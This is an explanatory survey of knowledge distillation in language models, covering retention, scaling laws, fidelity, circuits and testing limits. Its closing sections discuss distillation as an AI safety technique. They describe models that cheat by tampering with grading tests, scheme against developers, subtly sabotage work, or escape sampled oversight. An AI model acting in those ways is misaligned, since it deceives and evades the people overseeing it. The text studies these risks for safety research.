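*Ministral 3* (2026) describes three models from the French company Mistral. Mistral pruned a 24B-parameter model to 14B and trained the result to match the original's next-token probabilities. It then pruned that student to 8B and later to 3B, training each smaller model the same way with the 24B model as the teacher.

| Test | Teacher (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B | 3B as share of teacher |
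|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 108% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 88% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 87% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 75% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 64% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 45% |

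Even the smallest student beat its teacher at written mathematics, while factual recall fell steadily as the students got smaller. This is probably because a method of solving equations works on thousands of problems, whereas each fact takes up some of the model's limited storage and helps with few questions. Mathematical performance did fall on MathVista, where the problems include images. All the models used the same image-processing component, so the smaller students probably had trouble using its output.

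The reason the students overtook their teacher at mathematics is less clear. Mistral's developers found that a post-trained model teaches a student better during pretraining than a base model does, but the teacher scores in the table are for the base model. The students' training text may also have contained more mathematics than the teacher's.

The last column is a score ratio and has the same faults as other score ratios. Nobody has published versions of these models trained without the teacher, so their retention is unknown. The nearest substitute is another company's model of similar size. Ministral's 3B base model beat Qwen3's 4B base model on TriviaQA (59.2 to 53.0) and MATH (60.1 to 40.5), and lost on a corrected version of MMLU (73.5 to 75.9). Mistral's developers trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, and Qwen's on 36 trillion. The students were therefore competitive after far less training,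 but they also inherited pruned weights from the teacher, and it is impossible to tell how much distillation and the inherited weights each contributed.

### Rare cases, long tasks and calibration

Average scores are a poor measure of performance on rare inputs. A student that fails on a kind of input that makes up 1 in 10,000 loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The student that Hinton and colleagues trained without any 3s still got 97.9% of all test digits right, although it missed 13% of the 3s. *Distillation Scaling Laws* cites 2022 work that found that distillation's gains are uneven and that a student can amplify a teacher's small errors. A developer who cares about a rare case therefore has to test it separately.

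The evidence is also weak for long tasks. DeepSeek's comparison of its students covers mathematics, science questions and self-contained programming problems, but not tasks in which a model works as an agent for hours, using tools and reacting to the results. In the on-policy experiments by Ma and colleagues, a student matched its teacher at software engineering, but the teacher was a closely related specialist, not a much larger model.

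On-policy training may work less well for long mathematical answers. Li and colleagues took attempts by a 1.5B student that ran to more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. A teacher that can't correct a long attempt probably can't give useful feedback on its later tokens either. On-policy training worked best with answers of at most 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable when the limit was 10,000 or 15,000. The instability began at the end of the answers and spread toward the beginning as training went on.

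Off-policy training on long answers can go wrong too. When Mistral fine-tuned its 3B model on written-out reasoning, the model became wordy and repetitive, and sometimes never stopped writing. Mistral reduced the problem by training it to match another model's probabilities instead.

A student can remain well calibrated after distillation if it learns from the teacher's full probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the teachers were well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Students with 198 million parameters were also well calibrated when trained on the teachers' full probabilities. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token became overconfident.

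The probabilities a student learns depend on its training target. If a teacher gives one token a 60% probability and another 40%, a student trained only on the most likely token learns to give it 100%. Text sampled from the teacher would contain both tokens in the right proportions, but developers often keep only the answers that pass a check, which changes the proportions.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

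Most results on retention come from a few pairs of models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and other researchers, mainly at Apple, instead looked for a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They then measured each model's loss, which is its average cross-entropy on real text held out from training.

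For ordinary training, the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens closely follows

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss shrinks as the model or its training set grows. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

For a student with N_S parameters, distilled on D_S tokens from a teacher with loss L_T, the researchers found

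L_S = L_T + g · (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the student would have had after ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining symbols are again fitted positive constants. So the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a term for imperfect imitation, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one trained briefly if both predict text equally well. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

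A fair comparison of the two methods has to count the teacher's computation. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token, so running a teacher three times the student's size on a passage takes about as much computation as training the student on it. In that case, distillation covers only half as much text as ordinary training for the same total computation.

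The researchers conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training under two conditions. The teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching further students, and the student's training budget must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training catches up, even if the computation for running the teacher isn't counted. If someone has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a lower loss for the same total computation.

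With unlimited data, the lowest loss a student can reach depends only on its size, and distillation achieves that loss only with the ideal teacher. A student larger than its teacher can temporarily reach a lower loss than the teacher, but with enough further distillation it becomes a faithful copy and its loss rises back to the teacher's.

The formula predicts only loss on English web text, and most of the models scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token. The researchers expect their broad findings to hold for students trained only on a teacher's text, as R1's students were, but did not test this.

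### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A better teacher often produces a better student, but past some point the student stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

The formula above allows a better teacher to produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, L_T falls, which directly lowers the student's loss. But g grows as L_T falls, so imitation gets harder. The student gets worse once the second effect outweighs the first. The experiments showed the same pattern, with the KL divergence between student and teacher growing steadily as the teachers became more capable.

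The researchers also proved that the effect can occur in a simple mathematical setting. There, the ideal function is the sum of four separate patterns, each with strength 1. The squares of the strengths a model gives to the patterns can add up to at most 2. The student can represent only the first two patterns.

- A weak teacher that knows the same two patterns gives each its full strength of 1. Its distance from the ideal function is √2, or 1.41. The student copies it exactly and ends up at the same distance.
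- A strong teacher knows all four patterns, but has to reduce each to 0.71 to stay within the limit. Its distance is only 0.59. The student copies the two patterns it can represent, at a strength of 0.71, and its distance is 1.47.

The strong teacher used a compromise that helps only a model with all four patterns, and the student copied it without benefiting.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested the capacity gap in language-model pretraining. They distilled 24 teachers, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, into a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. The strongest teacher, which had 8 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, lowered the student's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 4%, from 12.2 to about 11.7. The teacher's own perplexity was 6.8, so the student retained about 9% of the teacher's advantage.

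On 15 benchmarks, the best teacher was the same size as the student and had trained on 300 billion tokens. It raised the student's scores by 4.3% on average, compared with 2.8% for the 8B teacher. If these percentages apply to the average score, the student recovered more than half of the same-size teacher's advantage and about a sixth of the 8B teacher's. But on text like the training data, the 8B teacher was slightly better (4.0% versus 3.3%), so the evidence that gains level off is stronger than the evidence that they reverse.

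Lu and Liu's student improved even with a teacher of the same size and training length that differed only in its random starting point. That teacher had almost no advantage to pass on, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the smoother training signal. The two weakest small teachers, which had trained on only 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on all three kinds of test.

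Student size matters as well. In *Switch-KD* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, replacing a 3B teacher with a 7B one raised a 1.5B student's average score from 64.8 to 65.3 but lowered a 0.5B student's from 60.1 to 59.8. Differences this small could be due to chance. Mistral's developers report a capacity gap in pretraining but not in post-training, where stronger teachers still helped.

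### Does the teacher have anything new to teach?

Capacity does not explain every failure. Li and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train the 1.5B student of R1 further. They computed a "gap recovery rate", which uses the retention formula with the student's earlier score as the baseline. The student recovered more than 80% of the gap to another 1.5B model, which had improved through reinforcement learning. It gained nothing from the 7B student of R1, even though that model scored slightly higher than the 1.5B teacher. The 7B student gained little from the 14B student but improved with a 7B teacher that had undergone reinforcement learning.

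All the unsuccessful teachers had trained on the same R1 solutions as their students. Li and colleagues argue that these teachers were better at the same thing but had nothing new to pass on. In one test, the researchers distilled the 7B student of R1 into the 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning. Although the teacher had the higher score, the 1.5B model fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. The training had made it imitate the teacher's way of reasoning, which worked less well in a smaller model. These experiments cover only mathematics and one training method.

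Armandpour and colleagues measured how closely a teacher's guidance matches the ideal update to the student. For their 0.6B student, the best guidance often came from the student model itself, with one of its own correct solutions in the prompt. On yes-or-no reading questions, this guidance had an average similarity of 0.047 to the ideal update, compared with 0.016 to 0.018 for teachers with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For a 1.7B student on the same questions, an 8B teacher did slightly better than any version of the student. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers trained no students in this experiment, so it doesn't show which teacher would produce the most capable student.

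A larger teacher can also give misleading feedback. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had student models answer each question several times and checked whether the distillation loss was lower for right or wrong answers. With a 1.7B student and a 32B teacher, the loss was lower for a wrong answer on 35% to 38% of mathematics questions and on 66% of questions from SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. With an 8B teacher, the SuperGPQA figure was 60%. The loss is a sum over all tokens, so answer length may have influenced the result. Zhan and colleagues also show that, for some combinations of models and data, distillation gave worse results than training without it.

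Other experiments found no such limit. In *ForkLeft* (2026), the students were diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once. An 8B student gained 1.5 points from an 8B teacher and 3.2 points from a stronger 30B one, and gains had not leveled off at the strongest teacher. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), the students were small classifiers that identify sprays of particles from collisions. All 30 improved on the main measure, and stronger teachers helped more. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) found both patterns with one 1.5B student. Gains grew as its teachers went from 7B to 32B within one family, but the 32B teacher produced a better student than the full R1.

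The best size for a teacher relative to its student depends on what the teacher has learned that the student hasn't, and on whether the student can follow the teacher's reasoning. A developer can choose a teacher by trying several on a small scale first.

### Copying a model from its text

Some American AI companies have accused Chinese competitors of copying their models by training on text those models generated. Whether or not that happened, the results above give some idea of how much ability a copy could gain.

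The R1 students show that training on text alone can transfer a lot of skill in a narrow area. The 32B student, trained only on written samples, scored 25.6 points higher on AIME than the same base model did after long reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek's developers had R1's complete reasoning and could generate as many samples as they liked. An outsider who sees only final answers has much less to train on. Without the teacher's probabilities, an outsider also needs many more samples. The students' weaker results on science questions suggest that 800,000 samples transfer much less than a large model knows.

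A model's owner may also be able to make it harder to copy. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to diverge from a typical student while still solving their tasks. The teachers kept their scores, but the performance of students distilled from them collapsed. A model's test results therefore don't determine how much of its ability a copy will keep.

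## Does the student compute the same function as its teacher?

A student can score as well as its teacher without giving the same answers. If both get 90 of 100 questions right, they may miss the same ten questions or entirely different ones, so they could agree on anywhere from 80 to 100 answers. Capability retention is 1 in all these cases because it compares only scores. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on the same inputs, whether or not they are correct. A developer who just wants a good small model can ignore fidelity, but it matters to someone who hopes to learn about a teacher by examining its student.

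A perfect copy would have the same accuracy as its teacher, so a student that scores higher must differ from it. Mistral's three students outscored their teacher on the MATH test by 4 to 12 percentage points, so each must have answered differently on at least that share of the problems.

Researchers usually measure fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same option first. The average KL divergence from teacher to student compares their full probability distributions. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 51%, they agree on the top answer, but the KL divergence is 0.62 nats.

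Accurate models agree with each other anyway, so high agreement between a student and its teacher doesn't always mean the student has copied the teacher. If one model is right on 95% of inputs and an unrelated one is right on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%. A fair test therefore needs a second student as a control, trained in the same way but from a different teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher about equally often, the first student has learned little that is specific to its own teacher.

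### Copying a network into an identical one

This control comes from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), the founding study of distillation fidelity. They mostly used students with the same architecture as the teacher and trained them on the teacher's outputs instead of true labels.

Their easy case was LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. They trained the teacher on only 200 images, so that it was right 84% to 86% of the time and had plenty of errors to copy. They then trained an identical network on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digit images and up to 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, so it must have reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

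The harder case was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student, a much deeper network called ResNet-56, agreed with its identically built teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the transfer set. As the transfer set grew, agreement rose but accuracy fell, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher and was now copying more of the teacher's errors.

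That pattern depends on the teacher. When the researchers used an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, the larger transfer set raised agreement and also slightly raised accuracy, since this teacher was clearly better than its student. The same team found imperfect copying in film reviews (classified as positive or negative) and in ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs:

| Task | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
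|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 88.4 |

With a single network as the teacher, the student was slightly more accurate than the teacher but disagreed with it on about one input in seven. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the copy had worked. In the control for the CIFAR-100 experiments, students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did, which makes the agreement figures even less impressive.

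### Why the copies fall short

Limited student capacity doesn't explain these results. A student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent it exactly, since it could have the same weights. When the teachers were ensembles, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by at most 2 to 3 points.

The transfer set might also have been too small or of the wrong kind. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of extending it, using an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. Blending pairs of images worked best, giving 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping at the same temperature. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers made the student worse on every measure.

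They also split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on that half or the other. Students that learned from images new to the teacher were more faithful but less accurate than those that reused the teacher's training images. The best agreement between student and teacher in this experiment was only about 85%.

The main cause was that optimization failed to find the parameters that would have matched the teacher. Students often disagreed with the teacher even on their training images. Agreement on the transfer set was 95% when it contained 50,000 artificial images, and 60% when it contained images that had been rotated, flipped upside down and recolored.

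To study this failure, the researchers distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into another with the same architecture. The student's predictions matched the teacher's on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. A different training algorithm gave a worse match. They then set the student's starting weights to a mixture of random numbers and the teacher's final weights. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but agreement reached almost 100% when the share was 37.5%.

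So a perfect copy existed, and training reached it when the student started nearby, but not from an ordinary starting point. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights didn't help. The student and teacher agreed on 77.1% of test images with those weights and 77.2% with fresh ones.

A varied transfer set rules out more of the wrong functions, but it is also harder for the student to fit. Students trained on images with all three distortions agreed with their teachers least during training, but on test images they agreed more than students trained with some of the gentler methods.

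Later work has partly revised the claim that fidelity and accuracy diverge. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the teacher's training data the student received. Distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% when the student had a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, but only from 74% to 77% when it had all of them. Across data sets of different sizes, the students whose agreement with the teacher improved most also tended to gain most in accuracy.

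Imitation therefore seems to help when the teacher has seen much more data than the student. The conflict that Stanton and colleagues found appears when an identical student has all the teacher's data and little left to learn from the teacher. But agreement never reached 100% in the newer experiments either.

### Agreement between language models

Researchers can compare a student language model with its teacher on final answers, written reasoning or individual tokens. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared answers and reasoning in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using three methods, and tested the students on 19 sets of mathematics, common-sense and instruction-following tasks. They measured agreement as the share of final answers that matched the teacher's,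 and compared the reasoning using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts have in common.

They then checked whether students that resembled their teachers more also performed better. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Correlation with student performance | Mathematics (6 tests) | Common sense (8 tests) |
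|---|---|---|
| Agreement on final answers | −0.63 to −0.09 | −0.32 to 0.21 |
| Similarity of written reasoning | −0.25 to 0.01 | not measured |

Most of these correlations are too weak to distinguish from chance. The paper's summary says this is true of all the mathematics results for agreement, but its table shows two significant negative correlations, −0.63 and −0.37, both on tests of short word problems.

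"Performance" here seems to mean a student's gain from distillation, not its final score, because the paper uses the same label for a quantity that falls as models get larger. If so, the negative values show that agreement is a poor guide to how much a student has gained, but not that accurate students agree less with their teachers.

The students did learn something from their teachers' outputs. When Ramesh and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the teacher's logits, one 0.5B student's mathematics score fell from 56% to 6%.

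Comparing individual tokens gives more detail. In Li and colleagues' successful on-policy runs, the overlap between the student's and the teacher's most likely next tokens rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it stalled. But when they compared two teachers with similar scores, both students ended with about the same overlap, and one student remained more accurate.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.7B student with a 4B teacher at 5.2 million positions in the student's own mathematical writing. Before distillation, the two models preferred different next tokens at 13.9% of positions. On-policy distillation resolved 35.5% of these disagreements but created new ones equal to 12.9% of the original number. On the same text, the trained student therefore still disagreed with its teacher at nearly 11% of positions.

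Many of these disagreements are harmless differences in wording. To measure how much the disagreements matter, the researchers replaced some of the untrained student's tokens with the teacher's choices as the student wrote. In failed attempts at selected problems, replacing a single token raised the success rate by 1.4 points. On a random set of problems, replacing about 400 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%.

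Replacing about 25 tokens where the KL divergence was high gave an accuracy 18 points higher than replacing a similar number at random disagreements. A count of disagreements weights them all equally, so it can't show whether they fall on the tokens that most affect accuracy.

This may partly explain why more agreement didn't reliably bring more accuracy during training. Li, Hou and colleagues also found runs in which the student's most likely token remained the same as its teacher's, but the student gave it less and less probability. Top-1 agreement didn't change at those positions, although the student produced the token less often.

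Comparing an agent with its teacher means comparing their sequences of actions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32B programming agent trained on records of Claude's work. The student used all the same kinds of action, but concentrated on fewer of them. Working like the teacher had very little to do with whether the student succeeded, since its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%.

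### Inside GPT-2 and its student

Two models can also reach the same answer by different internal steps. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) looked for such differences between GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and its student DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters, 6 layers). Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's information separately.

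The main task was to continue a series of numbers scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers switched off one component at a time by replacing its activity with an average from scrambled examples. They measured how much this changed the model's logit for the correct number minus its logit for a wrong one. If this difference fell by at least 20%, they counted the component as part of the circuit, the set of parts that do the task. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the difference fell by only 19% in GPT-2 and 20% in DistilGPT2, so the circuits account for most of the behavior.

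DistilGPT2 had kept three of the important attention heads in recognizable form, but depended on each of them much more:

| What the head does | Loss when switched off, GPT-2 | Loss when switched off, DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carries them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Works out the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Links each number to the one before | 28% | no such head found |

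The fourth head has no counterpart in the student. Two of GPT-2's MLPs, which together help compute the next number, seem to have merged in the student, where one MLP resembles both. Another of GPT-2's MLPs wrongly pushes the model toward repeating the last number. The student has nothing similar, which makes it better than GPT-2 in this respect.

Haskins and Adams conclude that students are less robust than their teachers, but they measured robustness to losing internal parts, not to unusual inputs. Switching off a component reduced GPT-2's performance by an average of 3% and DistilGPT2's by 12%. DistilGPT2 has half as many layers, so each part would probably matter more even without distillation. The researchers had no equally small model trained without a teacher, so they couldn't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

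The difference also appeared in two other pairs. The average loss was 6% for the language model BERT and 17% for its student DistilBERT. It was 0.8% for an 8B Llama model and 2.2% for a 4B student that started as a pruned version of its teacher. These comparisons cover simple tasks, and the researchers traced only a few components in the BERT pair and no full circuit in the Llama pair.

Similar parts don't guarantee similar behavior either. In another task, the models had to work out who receives something. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 strongly favors the right name. DistilGPT2 has rough counterparts of the heads that GPT-2 uses, but on average it slightly favors the wrong name. Some of its heads attend to the right words too weakly. Someone who recognized these heads in the student could easily conclude that it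 can do the task. This is a problem for any plan to gain assurance by inspecting a student's internals.

### What random tests can rule out

Suppose a student does much better than any of these and matches its teacher on all of 10,000 test inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is p and the tests are independent random samples, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, that gives

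p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a student matches its teacher on all 10,000 test inputs, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is 0.03% at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but at 0.03% the student could disagree with its teacher 300,000 times over a billion queries.

| Tests without a disagreement | Upper limit on the rate | Possible disagreements in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
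| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

To lower the limit to one disagreement in a billion queries, a developer would need more tests than the model will ever have queries. Random testing works well for showing that disagreements are uncommon, but not for ruling out a rare and disastrous one. If the student disagrees with its teacher on only one query in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss this 99% of the time.

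The calculation also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tests. If users start asking about something new, or an attacker picks the inputs, the limit no longer applies. The student that Hinton and colleagues trained without any 3s misread 13% of the 3s in the test set. If the test set had also lacked 3s, more testing would not have revealed these errors.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers should test a student separately on each property that matters for its use, such as calibration, resistance to attacks or refusing when it should. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) says that distillation can change social bias without affecting ordinary test scores, so developers should test for that too.

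Targeted tests can find differences between student and teacher that average scores miss. Wang cites MetaCompress, a method for testing distilled models that work with computer code. It rewrites inputs in ways that shouldn't change the models' behavior, then compares how the student and teacher respond. It found discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. Such tests are far more efficient than random sampling at finding the kinds of failure they target, but someone has to think of each kind first.

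## Why distil a model and have people inspect the copy?

Tests find only the failures that happen to turn up or that someone thought to look for. People who understood how a model works might also find failures that no test has triggered. Large models are too complicated for anyone to understand that well, so one idea is to distil a large model into a simpler one, inspect the simpler model, and use it in place of the original.

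### The argument in five premises

The argument that this procedure can certify a model runs as follows:

1. The teacher's behavior, or a selected part of it, is what the developers want.
2. The student reproduces that behavior.
3. The student is small or simple enough for people to inspect.
4. Inspection would reveal any harmful difference between what the student computes and the intended function.
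5. The student is still capable enough to be useful.

If all five premises hold and the inspectors find nothing, the developers have a useful student model and can justifiably claim that it never fails catastrophically. That claim extends to the teacher only on inputs where the two models agree, and many of the students described above disagreed with their teachers on more than a tenth of inputs.

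Inspectors will miss some harmful differences, so it matters how likely the student was to be harmful before they inspected it. Suppose they approve every safe student and catch 90% of the harmful ones. If half of all students are harmful, 9% of the approved ones will be harmful. If 99% of all students are harmful, 91% of the approved ones will be. Developers can therefore trust an imperfect inspection much more if they start with a good teacher and copy it carefully.

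When one premise fails, a weaker claim may survive:

| Premise that fails | What the developers can still claim |
|---|---|
| The teacher's behavior is what they want | Inspection can warn them about the student, but they have no safe model |
| The student reproduces it | The student may be safe and useful, but the teacher's good record is no evidence of that |
| The student is simple enough to inspect | The student has passed whatever tests they ran |
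| Inspection reveals any harmful difference | The student has none of the faults that the inspectors know how to recognize |
| The student is capable enough | They have a safe model of little use, except perhaps for simple jobs |

Some of the premises also conflict. A smaller student should be easier to inspect, but it loses more of the teacher's ability, especially its factual knowledge. A more faithful student also copies more of the teacher's faults.

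### Why not inspect the original?

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an article from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives several reasons to copy a suspect model. When developers first train a powerful model, they have to use whatever data makes it capable. Once the model exists, they can have it answer new inputs of their choosing, discard the answers they don't like, and train a student model on the rest. This might leave out the part of the original training that caused the problem.

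Suppose a model learned programming through reinforcement learning and often cheated, for example by tampering with the tests that graded its work. Redwood Research worries that this could turn it into a schemer, a model that pursues hidden aims against its developers. Filtering out attempts that involved cheating during the original training may not be practical, because the model also learned useful skills from them and reinforcement learning would reward any cheating the filter missed.

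Afterwards, the developers can train the finished model not to cheat on one set of tasks. This might not stop it from scheming, but it would give them mostly honest work. They could filter that work again and use it to train the original base model, which had never learned to scheme.

If the student fails inspection, the developers can change the data and train it again. This takes little compute when the teacher's extra abilities came from reinforcement learning. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the student caught up with such a teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Copying what a model learned in pretraining takes more compute. Redwood Research is unsure whether distillation could produce a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute.

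New attempts help only if the developers fix whatever caused the failure. If they just keep making students until one passes, and 99% of the students are harmful, the one that passes is still harmful 91% of the time.

Distillation also lets inspectors question a student while it is still learning. A scheming teacher might sabotage its work in ways too subtle for people to notice. To imitate the sabotage, the student has to understand it at some point. Redwood Research suggests asking the student about its training examples at that stage, before it becomes a schemer with a reason to lie.

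The version Redwood Research has in mind uses a student about as large as its teacher, to keep nearly all of the teacher's abilities. It therefore relies much more on well-chosen training data than on the student being simple enough to read. Redwood Research rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising. The filter on the training data may miss bad examples, and even harmless-looking examples may carry enough information about the teacher to give the student a similar internal structure. Training any sufficiently capable model to perform well may also tend to produce a schemer, in which case choosing different examples would probably not help.

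### Iterated distillation and amplification

In the cases above, developers start with a powerful teacher they don't trust. Paul Christiano proposed building a trustworthy teacher instead, through iterated distillation and amplification. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) explains the problem this scheme addresses. A model that learns to maximize a broad measure of success may become better than any person at a task, but the measure will never capture everything people care about. Training a model to imitate people is safer but limits it to roughly human ability.

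The scheme is meant to exceed human ability using only imitation or similarly narrow training. In Cotra's example, a human overseer, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do a personal assistant's work as H would. Cotra assumes that this works almost perfectly, which was well beyond the technology of 2018. A[0] is no more skilled than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies of it.

1. **First amplification.** H takes on a harder job with the help of many copies of A[0]. One copy finds a time for the client's team meetings, another orders lunch, and another balances the client's budget. H combines their answers. The team is slow and expensive, but makes better decisions than H could alone.
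2. **First distillation.** The developers train a new model, A[1], to reproduce the team's decisions quickly and without the team.
3. **Second amplification.** H now works with copies of A[1]. Each copy can do what previously took a whole team, so H can hand over larger tasks, such as planning the client's entire week.
4. **Second distillation.** The developers train A[2] to reproduce the decisions of this stronger team, and the cycle continues.

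In symbols, each round computes

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

If H consults ten copies in each round and every imitation is perfect, A[1] answers like a team of 11 people (H and ten copies of H). A[2] answers like H with ten such teams, which makes 111 people. The team grows about tenfold per round, but the compute needed to run the distilled model need not grow nearly as fast.

Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a slow search used those suggestions to look further ahead and find better ones. The network then learned to predict the result of the search, which made the next search stronger.

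Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried iterated amplification on algorithmic problems. The model efficiently learned complex behavior without any outside reward by combining solutions to easier subproblems. This is evidence that the cycle can build ability, but it is little evidence on whether an overseer's good intentions would survive many rounds, since such problems hardly involve intentions.

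Cotra lists three conditions the full scheme probably needs. Distillation must preserve alignment, meaning the student still acts in the overseer's interests. Amplification must also preserve alignment. And at least some people must be able, given enough time, to solve arbitrarily hard problems by dividing them among assistants.

Small copying errors could add up over a hundred rounds, so Christiano doesn't rely on imitation for safety. Alex Zhu explains this in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the assurance that the model is safe comes from the amplified team, which trains it to explain its decisions and penalizes it for harmful reasoning.

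The team can do this because it is stronger than its student. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. In the certification argument, the inspectors would then be a person with many trusted AI assistants, so the student would only have to be simple enough for that team to understand, even if a person working alone could not.

Thorough inspection takes a lot of work, so the team would check only a random sample of decisions and penalize any harmful ones heavily. If it checks 1% of decisions and never misses a harmful one in that sample, a model that weighs gains and penalties by their probability would avoid harmful decisions as long as the penalty is more than 99 times the gain from an undetected one. But this fails if one unchecked decision lets the model escape all later penalties.

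### Good on average, never catastrophic

For the distillation step, Christiano therefore requires that the student behave well on average and never fail catastrophically. Westover (2025), in *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, gives the example of someone asking whether an exotic nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. If the model wrongly answers that the weapon is safe, good answers to every other question don't make up for it.

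In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano explains when average behavior is enough. The stakes are low if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can collect new data and retrain the model before serious harm occurs. The goal is then to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T

Here ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the number of decisions the model makes before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose the constant is 1, ρ is 1 and k is 10. The total loss is then at most 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and at most 10,000 after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision.

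If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is so large that the limit is meaningless. Mathematicians have proved such limits only for simpler learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but has no proof. Even low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if thousands of them each make things slightly worse and people don't understand what the AI is doing.

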